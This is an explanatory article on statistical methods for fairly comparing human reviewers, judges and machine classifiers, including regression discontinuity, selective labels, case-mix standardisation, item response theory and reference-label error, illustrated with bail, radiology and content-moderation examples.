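The result is valid only if human accuracy and machine accuracy would each change smoothly across the threshold. Nobody can check this directly, because each is observed on only one side. The assumption would fail if spammers learned where the threshold was and reworded their posts to score just on the machine's side. Palomba and colleagues also worry that reviewers may put extra effort into a case because they know the machine escalated it. The measured jump would then include the effect of that effort and overstate how well the same people would do if they didn't know.

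Analysts can check indirectly for problems with the comparison. The number of cases should not jump at the threshold, and neither should characteristics that existed before the routing decision, such as the age of a user's account. Repeating the analysis at a made-up threshold, with the same decision-maker on both sides, should show no effect.

Even a valid regression discontinuity estimate applies only to cases near the threshold. In the 10,000-case example, people's average gain across the whole queue is 15 points, but the machine is probably most accurate on the cases that only just qualified for escalation, so the gain there could be close to zero. It should be close to zero if the organisation has chosen the threshold well. If people were clearly better on those cases, escalating a few more would raise the system's accuracy, and if they were clearly worse, escalating fewer would. A review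 queue can therefore be very useful even when the estimate is zero. Regression discontinuity is better suited to deciding whether to move the threshold than to judging the whole queue.

Palomba and colleagues found this pattern in artificial data with 10,000 test cases. At the threshold, people were 36 points worse than the model when the most accurate system kept 20% of cases for the model, and 49 points better when it kept 60%. There was no clear difference at 40% or 50%, where the system as a whole was also most accurate.

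Most of the results on real data were inconclusive. The test sets contained about 900 to 5,000 cases, and only those near the threshold provide much information. On chest X-rays, for example, one system's estimated gain was −16 points when the model kept 20% of cases, +73 points at 30% and −15 points at 40%. People's real advantage is unlikely to vary that much, so most of the variation is probably noise.

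The clearest positive result came from hate-speech posts, where people were about 35 points better than the model at the threshold when the model decided 90% of the posts itself. The published p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 51 points. The same-case comparison for the same system produced an interval only a third as wide. On galaxies, several estimates were significantly negative, but those results deserve little weight because made-up thresholds also produced significant effects, apparently because many galaxies had almost identical scores. An organisation that can save the machine's answer to each escalated case would learn far more from that than from this method.

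### Outcomes that a decision hides

All these methods assume that somebody can find out the correct answer to any case. In content moderation, an auditor can look again at a post that a reviewer removed, but in some other kinds of work, the decision itself prevents anyone from finding out whether it was correct.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting this problem as a graduate student while advising a company that made small loans. The company wanted to know whether a machine could improve on its loan officers. D'Amour could check whether borrowers had repaid the loans that officers approved and the machine would have refused, but there was no loan to check when an officer had refused an applicant whom the machine would have approved.

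Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Only a released defendant can fail to return to court, so the records show which released defendants missed court but not which detained defendants would have turned up.

A method called contraction relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random and gives each judge 100 defendants. Judge A releases 90 of them and judge B releases 70. An algorithm ranks judge A's 90 released defendants by risk, and the analyst removes the 20 ranked highest. The analyst knows the outcomes of all 90, so they can count how many of the remaining 70 missed court.

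| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 of 100 | 18 |
| Judge A's releases, without the 20 that the algorithm ranks as riskiest | 70 of 100 | 9 |
| Judge B | 70 of 100 | 13 |

At a release rate of 70%, the algorithm's selection leads to 9 missed appearances and judge B's leads to 13. Keeping the release rate equal matters because any judge can reduce missed appearances by detaining more people.

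Contraction depends on cases being randomly assigned to judges. If judge A handled mostly minor offences, the comparison with judge B would be worthless. Contraction also works only for release rates below that of the most lenient judge, and it relies heavily on that one judge's cases. With 100 defendants each, the difference between nine and 13 could easily be due to chance.

A less obvious problem is that the algorithm did not choose 70 people from all 100, because judge A had already detained ten. Suppose that on its own it would have released six of those ten, along with 64 of the people judge A released, and that eight of the 64 missed court. Its total number of missed court dates would then be between eight and 14, depending on how the six people who stayed in jail would have behaved, so the algorithm alone could be better or worse than judge B. If judge A noticed something in the courtroom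 that made those ten people look risky, contraction credits the algorithm with the judge's insight.

If every judge detains the same kind of defendant, the method has no data on how such people behave after release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests using the experts' shared decision to fill in the missing outcomes. That is reasonable when experts agree because they know something relevant, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, the filled-in data would make the prejudice look like accuracy.

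### Judges who override an algorithm

Several researchers have compared judges with algorithms at equal release rates. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), influential 2018 work by Kleinberg and colleagues showed that an algorithm can do substantially better than a bail judge working alone. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who already had an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. Their data come from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where cases were assigned to judges almost at random. They counted missing court or being arrested for a new crime as misconduct.

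To compare the algorithm with a judge who releases, say, 70% of defendants, Angelova and colleagues need to know what would have happened if the court had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. Judges detained some of those people, so part of that outcome is unknown. Angelova and colleagues estimate it from the pattern across all the judges, whereas contraction would use only the most lenient judge's cases.

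Suppose 10% of the people released committed misconduct when judges released 70% of this low-risk group, 11% when judges released 80%, and 12% when judges released 90%. Extending the line to 100% suggests that 13% of the whole group would have committed misconduct if everyone had been released. That estimate is the algorithm's misconduct rate at a 70% release rate, and the researchers can compare it with the judge's actual rate. They repeat the calculation for a range of release rates.

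On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

The better judges released a similar share of defendants to the other judges and had similar experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the algorithm's data in much the same way, so the difference seems to come from how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in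 which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Angelova and colleagues describe this evidence about the judges' reasoning as suggestive.

The main result depends on extending the line correctly. If the people even lenient judges detain are much more dangerous than the trend suggests, the algorithm's true misconduct rate would be higher and the judges would look better. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with differently shaped lines, and with a version that stops the line at the most lenient judge and considers a range of possibilities for everyone else. The result also assumes that judges aim only to prevent misconduct, as the law requires. A judge who detained people for another reason would look unskilled. Results were similar for several definitions of misconduct and for different groups of defendants.

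Many studies that use differences between judges must also assume that a stricter judge makes the same decisions as a more lenient one, plus some additional harsh ones. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) shows how this can fail when judges differ in skill. In one example, three judges each hear cases against 600 negligent people and 400 careful ones. The strictest judge finds 590 people liable, and the most lenient finds 510. The strictest judge correctly finds 240 more negligent people liable and wrongly finds 160 fewer careful people liable, so the difference of 80 does not represent 80 borderline cases. Angelova and colleagues' method does not require judges to be equally skilled, because if a judge released everybody in a group, skill could not affect who was released.

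These findings do not show that people do badly on the cases in a review queue, because the judges chose which recommendations to override, whereas the machine selects the cases in a queue. Overriding a machine that is confident and correct does harm, but a queue of low-confidence cases gives reviewers fewer chances to do so. The differences between judges are more relevant to review queues, since an average gain from escalation close to zero could hide a few reviewers who improve decisions a lot and many who make them worse.

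### Judges with and without recommendations

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses an experiment instead of relying on differences between judges. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. For a random half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system based on a person's age and criminal history. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. It counts a decision as wrong if the person got a signature bond and was then arrested for a new crime, or if they had to post cash bail but would not have been arrested for a new crime on a signature bond.

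Selective labels hide the second kind of mistake, because nobody knows how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment still makes it possible to measure how the number of these mistakes differs between judges with and without recommendations. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and N in each would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Judges give signature bonds to 560 of the N without recommendations and 580 with them, so N − 560 and N − 580 people face unnecessary cash bail. N is unknown, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups, so the difference is about 20 whatever N is.

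The tool's recommendations made no significant difference to the judges' error rate, although they did change some of their decisions. Judges decided differently from the tool in slightly more than 30% of cases when they couldn't see its recommendation, and agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often when they could.

Comparing judges with the tool acting alone is harder, because no group of people had their bail decided by the tool. It would have given signature bonds to some people who faced cash bail in reality, and nobody knows how they would have behaved on signature bonds. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the range of possible answers. D'Amour explains how they narrow it by using both groups in the experiment. Suppose a tool would give signature bonds to 70% of people arrested. Judges without recommendations also gave signature bonds to some of these people.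 Those who then stayed out of trouble make up 50% of everyone arrested, and those who got into trouble make up 8%. For judges with recommendations, the shares are 45% and 12%.

Either group alone leaves the behaviour of at least 12% of people unknown. But because both groups are random samples of the same population, at least 50% of people must belong to the first category and at least 12% to the second. Nobody can belong to both, so only 8% remain unknown. D'Amour notes that this gives a tighter range than the approach in *The Selective Labels Problem*, which would use only the more lenient group.

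On its own, the tool would have required unnecessary cash bail significantly more often than the judges did. The two did not clearly differ in how often they would have released people who were then arrested again. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the tool's decisions are less accurate than the judges', but their overall result does not fully support this. The comparison clearly favours the judges only if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that leads to a new arrest. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the comparison is inconclusive for the full sample, although it favours the judges for non-white defendants.

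Llama 3, an open language model, was also harsher than the judges when given the same information as the tool. Much stronger models are now available, so this result is weak evidence of what a language model could do today.

The experiment needs fewer assumptions than either contraction or Angelova and colleagues' extrapolation. It still assumes that a recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if a judge told a defendant their risk score and this changed the defendant's behavior. It also assumes that recommendations in some cases don't influence the judge's decisions in others. If judges gradually learned how the tool worked and began to apply its reasoning in every case, the measured effect of the recommendations would be too small. The data are interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the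 results as an illustration of their method.

The two bail studies make different comparisons, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether judges or algorithms are better. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so their result reflects how well judges and the algorithm can tell risky defendants from safe ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the judges' decisions with the tool's actual recommendations, which were harsher. A harsh cut-off produces more unnecessary bail even if the tool ranks people well. The studies also involved different courts and tools, so both results could be right. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can evaluate any rule whose decisions an analyst can calculate from the records, so it could test the tool with a more lenient cut-off on the same data.

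## How are accuracy figures adjusted for difficulty?

Judges are fairly easy to compare when courts assign cases at random, but review teams often give the hardest cases to their most experienced people, who may then have the lowest scores. Analysts can partly correct for this by sorting cases by difficulty and calculating each reviewer's standardised accuracy, which is the accuracy the reviewer would have on a stated mix of cases that is the same for everyone.

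### Two reviewers with different cases

Suppose reviewers A and B each decide 1,000 escalated cases, which the organisation has sorted into moderate and hard. A gets 800 hard cases and B gets 200.

| | Moderate cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 90% (180 of 200) | 70% (560 of 800) | 74% (740 of 1,000) |
| Reviewer B | 88% (704 of 800) | 65% (130 of 200) | 83.4% (834 of 1,000) |

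A is more accurate than B on both kinds of case but scores 9.4 points lower overall, which is another example of Simpson's paradox.

Statisticians call the groups of cases strata, and sorting cases into them stratification. Direct standardisation applies each reviewer's accuracy in each stratum to one common case mix:

standardised accuracy = Σ wₛ × aₛ,

where wₛ is the share of stratum s in the common mix and aₛ is the reviewer's accuracy on it. On an even mix of moderate and hard cases, A scores (0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 70%) = 80% and B scores (0.5 × 88%) + (0.5 × 65%) = 76.5%, so the ranking reverses.

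A would lead on any mix, by two points if every case were moderate and by five if every case were hard. The choice of mix matters more when reviewers have different strengths. A third reviewer who got 94% of moderate cases and 62% of hard ones right would beat A if fewer than one in three cases were hard, and lose if more were. The mix of the whole queue is a sensible standard because it reflects the team's real work.

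Standardised figures can be imprecise. B has decided only 200 hard cases, but they determine half of B's standardised score. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead of 3.5 points runs from about −0.9 to 7.9, so B might be just as good. The raw gap of 9.4 points in B's favour has an interval of about 6 to 13 points. Only the raw gap is statistically significant, so a manager who relied on significance would choose the misleading comparison over the fairer one.

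### Observed and expected errors

Indirect standardisation leaves each reviewer's case mix as it is and calculates how many errors an average reviewer would have made on it. A and B together got 116 of 1,000 moderate cases wrong (11.6%) and 310 of 1,000 hard ones (31%). At those rates, an average reviewer would have made (200 × 0.116) + (800 × 0.31) = 271.2 errors on A's cases, and A made 260. The same reviewer would have made 154.8 errors on B's cases, and B made 166. Dividing observed by expected errors gives 0.96 for A and 1.07 for B, so A made 4% fewer errors than expected and B made 7% more.

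This method suits reviewers who have few cases in some strata, because it uses their total number of errors rather than their accuracy in each stratum. But each reviewer's ratio describes performance on a different set of cases, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable.

Hospitals have the same problem when they compare death rates. Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, imagine two hospitals with 5,000 patients each. In both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of other patients die, compared with expected rates of 6% and 2%. The first hospital has 1,000 urgent patients and 190 deaths, against an expected 140, so its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 136%. The second has 4,000 urgent patients and 160 deaths, against an expected 260, so its ratio is just over 61%. A patient would face the same risk in either hospital. The second looks more than twice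 as good because it has more urgent patients, who do better than expected in both hospitals.

The effect was much smaller in real data. When Pouw and colleagues recalculated the ratios of 61 Dutch hospitals as if each had the average share of urgent patients, the ratios changed by −2.6% to +5.5%. The same hospitals still did significantly better or worse than expected. However, the hospitals' shares of urgent patients ranged only from 38% to 76%, and reviewers' case mixes can differ by more.

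Direct standardisation avoids this problem but fails if a stratum is empty. Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, give the example of a hospital with death rates of 20% for children, 10% for adults and 20% for elderly people. A second hospital treats no children and has death rates of 12% for adults and 24% for elderly people. If the common mix is 25% children, 50% adults and 25% elderly people, the formula gives 15% for the first hospital and 12% for the second. The second looks better because the formula in effect gives it a death rate of zero for children, although its rates for adults and elderly people are both a fifth higher than the first hospital's.

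Rescaling the second hospital's weights to add up to one raises its rate to 16%, only 7% worse than the first hospital's. Leaving children out for both hospitals gives rates of 13.3% and 16%, which restores the full difference. The same approach works for reviewers, but the result covers only the kinds of case both have handled.

Empty strata become common when many characteristics affect difficulty. A model for English hospitals had over 5,000 combinations of characteristics, and each of the 146 hospitals lacked patients in some of them. Nicholl and colleagues instead predict each patient's risk of death from all the characteristics together, divide patients into bands by predicted risk, and standardise over the bands. Ten bands gave almost the same ranking of hospitals as 25. Two of the eight worst hospitals under conventional direct standardisation were not among the worst 40 under the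 new method. A moderation team could predict the risk of a reviewer error from the post's language, its format and the policy involved, but the prediction would miss anything that makes a post hard and isn't in the records.

### Measuring difficulty

Both kinds of standardisation assume that somebody has sorted the cases correctly by difficulty. An organisation could sort them by the machine's confidence, disagreement among reviewers, decision time or an expert's rating, but all of these can mislead.

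Machine confidence is the easiest measure of difficulty to obtain because the software has already recorded it, but it measures difficulty for the machine. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, treated 21 language models as a class of students and estimated how hard exam questions were for them. On 667 medical licensing questions, the models' difficulty ranking had a correlation of only 0.13 with that of real medical students, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Of the third of questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the models. The correlation was low partly because nearly all the models got most of the questions right, which left little variation in difficulty to rank. On maths questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, the correlation was 0.39. *RIDE* (2025) reports a similar correlation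 of 0.34 between how hard maths problems were for 35 models and how hard humans rated them.

Grouping cases by machine confidence to compare people with the machine is also circular. If the machine is calibrated, its scores track exactly how hard cases are for the machine but only loosely how hard they are for people, so people will seem to cope better with "hard" cases. If the same score also decided which cases to escalate, people and the machine may have no strata in common.

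Disagreement among reviewers is a more direct measure of difficulty for people. *Global Radiomic Features from Mammography for Predicting Difficult-To-Interpret Normal Cases* scores 361 healthy mammograms by the share of readers who wrongly reported cancer, and divides them into thirds. The study had 537 readers, so one person's answer made little difference. With only three reviewers per case, a reviewer's own mistake can move a case into the hard group. If a case counts as hard whenever anyone gets it wrong, every reviewer, however careless, will be 100% accurate on the easy cases.

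Calculating difficulty from other people's answers avoids this. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* acknowledges a mild version of the problem, because the five radiologists who determined the difficulty scores were also among the readers in the analysis. They supplied less than 0.56% of the data, so any bias was probably small. Difficulty scores based on disagreement also miss cases on which everyone makes the same mistake.

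Decision time can indicate difficulty when tasks are long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluator METR, uses the time people need for a task to predict whether an AI will succeed at it. Time seems a worse guide in content moderation. A reviewer may take ten minutes to reach an obvious violation at the end of a video, and two seconds to misread a sarcastic comment. A reviewer who rushes would also make their own cases look easy, so these times should come from other people too.

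Experts' difficulty ratings depend on who gives them. In *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019) analysed an FBI study in which 169 fingerprint examiners compared pairs of prints and rated the difficulty of each comparison. Some examiners consistently gave higher ratings than others but were no less accurate. Examiners also tended to overrate the difficulty of middling pairs and underrate that of pairs people nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

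Language models are not yet an obvious replacement for expert raters. Li and colleagues showed models each question with its answer and asked how hard students would find it. The models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with students' actual results. GPT-5 scored 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1, which scored 0.44. More capable models didn't reliably do better in this group, though models released since then may.

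Difficulty measures based on people's errors also depend on what people do when they are unsure. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) explains that someone who says "different person" when in doubt will do well on pairs of different people and badly on pairs of the same person. A reviewer who removes posts when in doubt will likewise find violations easy and permitted posts hard. Two teams with different habits could therefore rank the difficulty of the same posts differently, even if they were equally good at telling violations from permitted posts.

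### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, avoids the need to sort cases beforehand. It estimates the ability of each decider and the difficulty of each case from the same table of right and wrong answers. The one-parameter version, or Rasch model, is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

In this model, a case's difficulty is a point on the same scale as a reviewer's ability, and no longer a probability of error. A reviewer whose ability equals a case's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher and 27% if it is one unit lower.

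The formula implies that the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, are exp(ability − difficulty). Suppose two deciders with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ judge a case of difficulty b, and their mistakes are unrelated once the difficulty is known. The chance that only the first is right, divided by the chance that only the second is right, is

exp(θ₁ − b) / exp(θ₂ − b) = exp(θ₁ − θ₂).

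The difficulty cancels out, so the cases that only the person or only the machine got right show the gap in ability between them. In the earlier same-case comparison of 1,000 escalated cases, only the person was right on 300 and only the machine was right on 150. The ratio is 2, so the person's ability is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69.

This makes it possible to compare people who have no cases in common. Suppose a Spanish-language reviewer and an English-language reviewer have each judged some of the same posts as a bilingual colleague. Of the Spanish posts that only one of the two judged correctly, the Spanish-language reviewer got 60 right and the bilingual colleague got 30, so the Spanish-language reviewer's ability is higher by ln(60/30), or 0.69. Of the equivalent English posts, the bilingual colleague got 45 right and the English-language reviewer got 30, so the colleague's ability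 is higher by ln(45/30), or 0.41. The Spanish-language reviewer's ability is therefore 1.10 higher than the English-language reviewer's. On a case that the English-language reviewer had a 50% chance of getting right, someone with the higher ability would have a 75% chance. The comparison holds even if the Spanish posts were much harder than the English ones.

The calculation assumes that the bilingual reviewer is equally good in both languages. Without any shared cases, it would be impossible to tell from the data which team was better, because adding one unit to the ability of every Spanish-language reviewer and to the difficulty of every Spanish post would leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged.

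In the fingerprint study, each examiner received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, so some had harder sets than others. After adjusting for difficulty, Luby and colleagues found that examiners who all scored between 94% and 96% had substantially different estimated abilities. However, they treated the 4,907 "inconclusive" answers, about 29% of the total, as missing at random. Examiners probably gave this answer more often when they were unsure, so someone who answered "inconclusive" on the pairs they found hard could look more able than someone who gave a definite answer on every pair.

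### Can one scale hold people and machines?

The one-parameter model can compare people with machines only if each case is equally difficult for both. This is an example of what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that two deciders with the same ability have the same chance of a given result, whichever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls it a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. Analysts can test it by estimating the difficulties once from people's answers and once from machines' answers, then comparing the two sets of estimates. The weak correlations that Li and colleagues found suggest that many sets of exam questions would fail this test.

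A model with several kinds of skill can describe such differences. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, introduced CAIMIRA, an early application of this idea to people and modern AI systems. Its formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ rₖ(sₖ − dₖ))),

where sₖ is the decider's level of skill k, dₖ is the case's difficulty on that skill and rₖ is how relevant the skill is to the case. The relevance values add up to one.

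Suppose a person has a skill of 2 at judging tone and 0 at recognising known images, a machine has a skill of 0 at tone and 2 at images, and all the difficulties are zero. On a post where tone has a relevance of 0.9 and images 0.1, the person has an 86% chance of being right and the machine 55%. On a post with the opposite relevance values, the figures swap. With equal numbers of both kinds of post, the person and the machine would have the same ability on a single scale, and the predicted accuracy for both would be about 70% on every post. This would hide the reason for using both, which is that each is better on a different kind of post.

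Gor and colleagues modeled more than 300,000 answers from 155 trivia players and about 70 AI systems. The 3,042 items came from quiz questions that reveal clues one at a time. The model used five kinds of skill because adding more barely improved its predictions. People did best on questions with indirect clues that avoided naming people or places, while the largest language models often beat them on questions about historical events.

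The human side of the comparison is less solid than you would expect from the number of answers. Only five players had answered more than 1,500 questions each, and most had answered a few dozen. Gor and colleagues therefore combined players into artificial players of up to 15 members, usually taking the majority vote as the group's answer. A group of 15 may know far more than any of its members. The questions had been public since 2011, so the models may have been trained on some of them. The models are now old, so the relative strengths of humans and models may have changed, but the method still works for newer models.

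More recent work has returned to a single scale. *AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 18 models on trivia questions about audio clips, such as naming a film from its music. People's free-form answers were right 32% of the time and the models' 9%. On the ability scale, people averaged about 0.05 and the models about −2.9. Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the order of the models, as expected if they all attempted the same questions.

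Adjustment matters much more for the human participants, but there is little data for it. Participants made 1,517 guesses about a set of 9,690 questions, so most questions had no human answer and their difficulty had to be estimated from the models' answers. Participants could also choose questions that matched their expertise. Item response theory corrects for questions that are easy for everyone, but a person who picks opera questions because they know opera will still look more able than they would on a random selection. The gap between people and these models is probably too large for this effect to explain, but it could easily produce a smaller gap.

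*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) combines right-or-wrong answers with probabilities in one model. A system that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 contributes 0.7 to the calculation instead of 1. This could help compare reviewers, who answer yes or no, with a classifier that records scores. But the method also assumes measurement invariance, and the paper applies it only to language models. Even among these, estimated abilities shifted systematically between two testing procedures. Running one language model many times doesn't help much, because it adds no new independent test-takers.

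For an organisation with one machine and many reviewers, item response theory is therefore more useful for comparing the reviewers with each other than with the machine. It is safer to compare a reviewer with the machine by having both judge the same cases.

### Cases that people never see

All these methods need overlap, meaning that each decider must have judged some cases of every kind the comparison covers. Overlap, like positivity, fails when a fixed confidence threshold decides who gets which cases. Suppose people see only cases where the machine's confidence is below 0.8. They are right on 70% of cases between 0.5 and 0.6, 74% between 0.6 and 0.7, and 78% between 0.7 and 0.8. A straight line through these figures predicts 82% for cases between 0.8 and 0.9 and 86% for those above 0.9. But if the cases above 0.8 are obvious to anyone, people might be right on 99% of them. When the machine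 closes 9,000 of 10,000 cases, the guessed accuracy on those cases gets 90% of the weight in the estimate of people's overall accuracy.

Better knowledge of the escalated cases doesn't show how accurate reviewers would be on the cases machines removed. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) considers medical trials that admit only patients below a certain level on a blood test. Even if researchers know exactly how a treatment's effect varies below that level, they have learned nothing about patients above it. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) similarly explains that researchers can't use a statistical model to estimate how a subgroup responds if the sample includes nobody from it.

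Item response theory has the same limit. If only the machine has judged the easy cases, researchers must estimate their difficulty from the machine's answers. Predictions of human accuracy then depend on the assumption that people and the machine find the same cases easy.

Some gaps are less serious than others. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) distinguishes kinds of patient who are missing from the data by chance from kinds who could never have appeared in it. A reviewer who hasn't seen any hard Portuguese posts this month will probably see some eventually. But if a threshold never sends people easy cases, the gap will remain until the organisation changes the routing, for example by adding a random audit.

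### Differences within strata and random assignment

Even with full overlap, cases within a stratum can differ in difficulty. Suppose the hard stratum contains some very hard cases, and A and B are equally skilled, both getting 75% of the ordinary hard cases right and 55% of the very hard ones. If a quarter of A's hard cases are very hard, A will be right on 70% of the stratum. If half of B's are, B will be right on 65%. These are the figures in the two-reviewer example, so A's five-point lead on hard cases could come entirely from differences that the strata don't capture. Narrower strata would reduce the problem, but each would contain fewer cases and more would be empty.

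The simplest safeguard is to assign cases to reviewers at random. Each reviewer then gets the same mix of cases on average, even in aspects of difficulty that nobody has measured. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* describes a study of 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Radiologists working at the same place and time received cases nearly at random, so differences in their results were unlikely to come from differences in their patients. The researchers found that radiologists differed substantially in their skill at diagnosing pneumonia.

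Organisations should check that an existing system assigns cases almost randomly. *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026) tested this for judges in Philadelphia by comparing those who heard cases in the same small part of the court calendar. Narrower comparisons could make the judges' cases more alike, but the selected version covered only 28.6% of eligible cases, and those were still only moderately balanced between judges. The paper advises against treating the assignments as cleanly random.

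A review platform has an easier task because its software can assign each case at random to a qualified reviewer. Random assignment also makes comparisons more precise. If A and B each decided 500 moderate and 500 hard cases, A's 3.5-point lead would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. With their original case mixes, each would need to decide about 1,550 cases for the same precision. A team that wants its specialists to handle most of the hardest cases could randomise only part of everyone's workload and compare reviewers on that part.

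## What if the correct answers on hard cases are uncertain?

Giving every reviewer the same mix of cases makes their scores comparable, but each score still measures only how often the reviewer agrees with the reference answers. Those answers usually come from people who have similar training to the reviewers and tend to find the same cases hard. The reference answers are therefore likely to be wrong more often for cases in a review queue than for cases the machine closed.

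Some published test sets show signs of this uncertainty. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used seven language models to judge 250 items. Some of the items the models disagreed about most had official answers that were hard to settle, so some of the models' apparent error may have been labelling error. Nobody checked the labels systematically, so it is unclear how much. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really ‘True’?*, warn more generally against treating experts' labels as objective when the knowledge behind them is uncertain.

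### How wrong reference answers change a score

Suppose a case needs a yes or a no. The reviewer is right with probability a, the reference answer is wrong with probability e, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. The reviewer's answer matches the reference if both are right, which has probability a(1 − e). It also matches if both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. That has probability (1 − a)e, so

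measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

| | Machine-decided cases | Escalated cases |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of whoever decides | 99% | 85% |
| Error rate of the reference answers | 1% | 15% |
| Measured accuracy | 98.0% | 74.5% |

The true gap is 14 points and the measured gap is 23.5, so 9.5 points come from errors in the reference answers. A reviewer who never made a mistake would score 85% on this queue.

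Label error has the opposite effect when people and the machine decide the same cases. If their true accuracies are h and m, the formula gives

measured gain = (1 − 2e) × (h − m).

With e at 15%, a true 15-point gain from escalation would look like 10.5 points. An organisation could therefore underestimate both how good its reviewers are and how much they help.

Anyone who knows e can reverse the calculation. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a general version for a checker who makes the two kinds of mistake at different rates. If the checker accepts a share q of all decisions, accepts right decisions with probability s and accepts wrong ones with probability α, then

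true accuracy = (q − α) / (s − α).

In the example, q is 74.5%, s is 85% and α is 15%, which gives the reviewers' true accuracy of 85%. But the result depends heavily on the error rate assumed for the reference answers. The organisation would estimate the reviewers' accuracy at 80.6% if it believed that 10% of its reference answers were wrong, and at 90.8% if it believed that 20% were. Finding the real error rate requires better answers for at least a sample of the cases.

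When a language model checks the answers, people still have to provide labels to measure its error rates. Choi and colleagues had each of eight models check the answers of the other seven, which makes 56 pairs. On a test with text questions, only six pairs would need fewer human labels to measure the checker's error rates than for people to check the answers directly. On a test that included images, no pair would. A checker that accepts nearly everything can look accurate when most answers are right, even if it is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

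### X-rays that divide the experts

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often radiologists match a reference panel whose members disagree. They used the same 500 chest X-rays as Alur and colleagues and again compared three radiologists with the majority vote of five others, this time on nine findings. The three radiologists matched the majority about 95% of the time when the panel was unanimous and about 63% of the time when it split 3–2.

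That is close to what a very simple model predicts. If three in five experts choose the majority answer, another expert from the same profession should choose it about 60% of the time. The three radiologists could therefore have scored this low without being careless.

People's lead over a machine also changes. The next table compares the radiologists with Google's Gemini 3 on one finding, support devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

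| Panel's vote | X-rays | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy | Radiologists' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 points |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 points |
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Gemini 3 was even slightly ahead on the 3–2 X-rays when measured by F1, which combines precision and recall, but 50 cases are too few to conclude much from this.

Errors in the reference answers alone could produce this pattern. If the majority vote were wrong on 40% of the 3–2 X-rays, a true lead of 26 points would appear to be about five. But radiologists may really lose most of their advantage on unclear images. The data can't separate the two explanations, because nobody has a better answer than the panel's for those 50 X-rays.

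Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how much the experts agreed, and trusting comparisons most where agreement was high. This is good advice for finding out whether a decider is competent. But disputed cases may be a large part of the work in a review queue, and an organisation that reported only the unanimous cases would leave them out of the reviewers' score.

### Errors that a decider shares with the reference

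So far the reviewer's mistakes have been unrelated to those in the reference answers. If they overlap, the decider gets credit for repeating them. Let d be the decider's true error rate and w the share of all cases on which the decider and the reference are both wrong. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so

measured accuracy = 1 − d − e + 2w.

Suppose people are really 85% accurate on a queue, the machine is 80% accurate, and the reference answers are wrong 15% of the time.

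| | People's measured accuracy | Machine's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes are unrelated | 74.5% | 71% |
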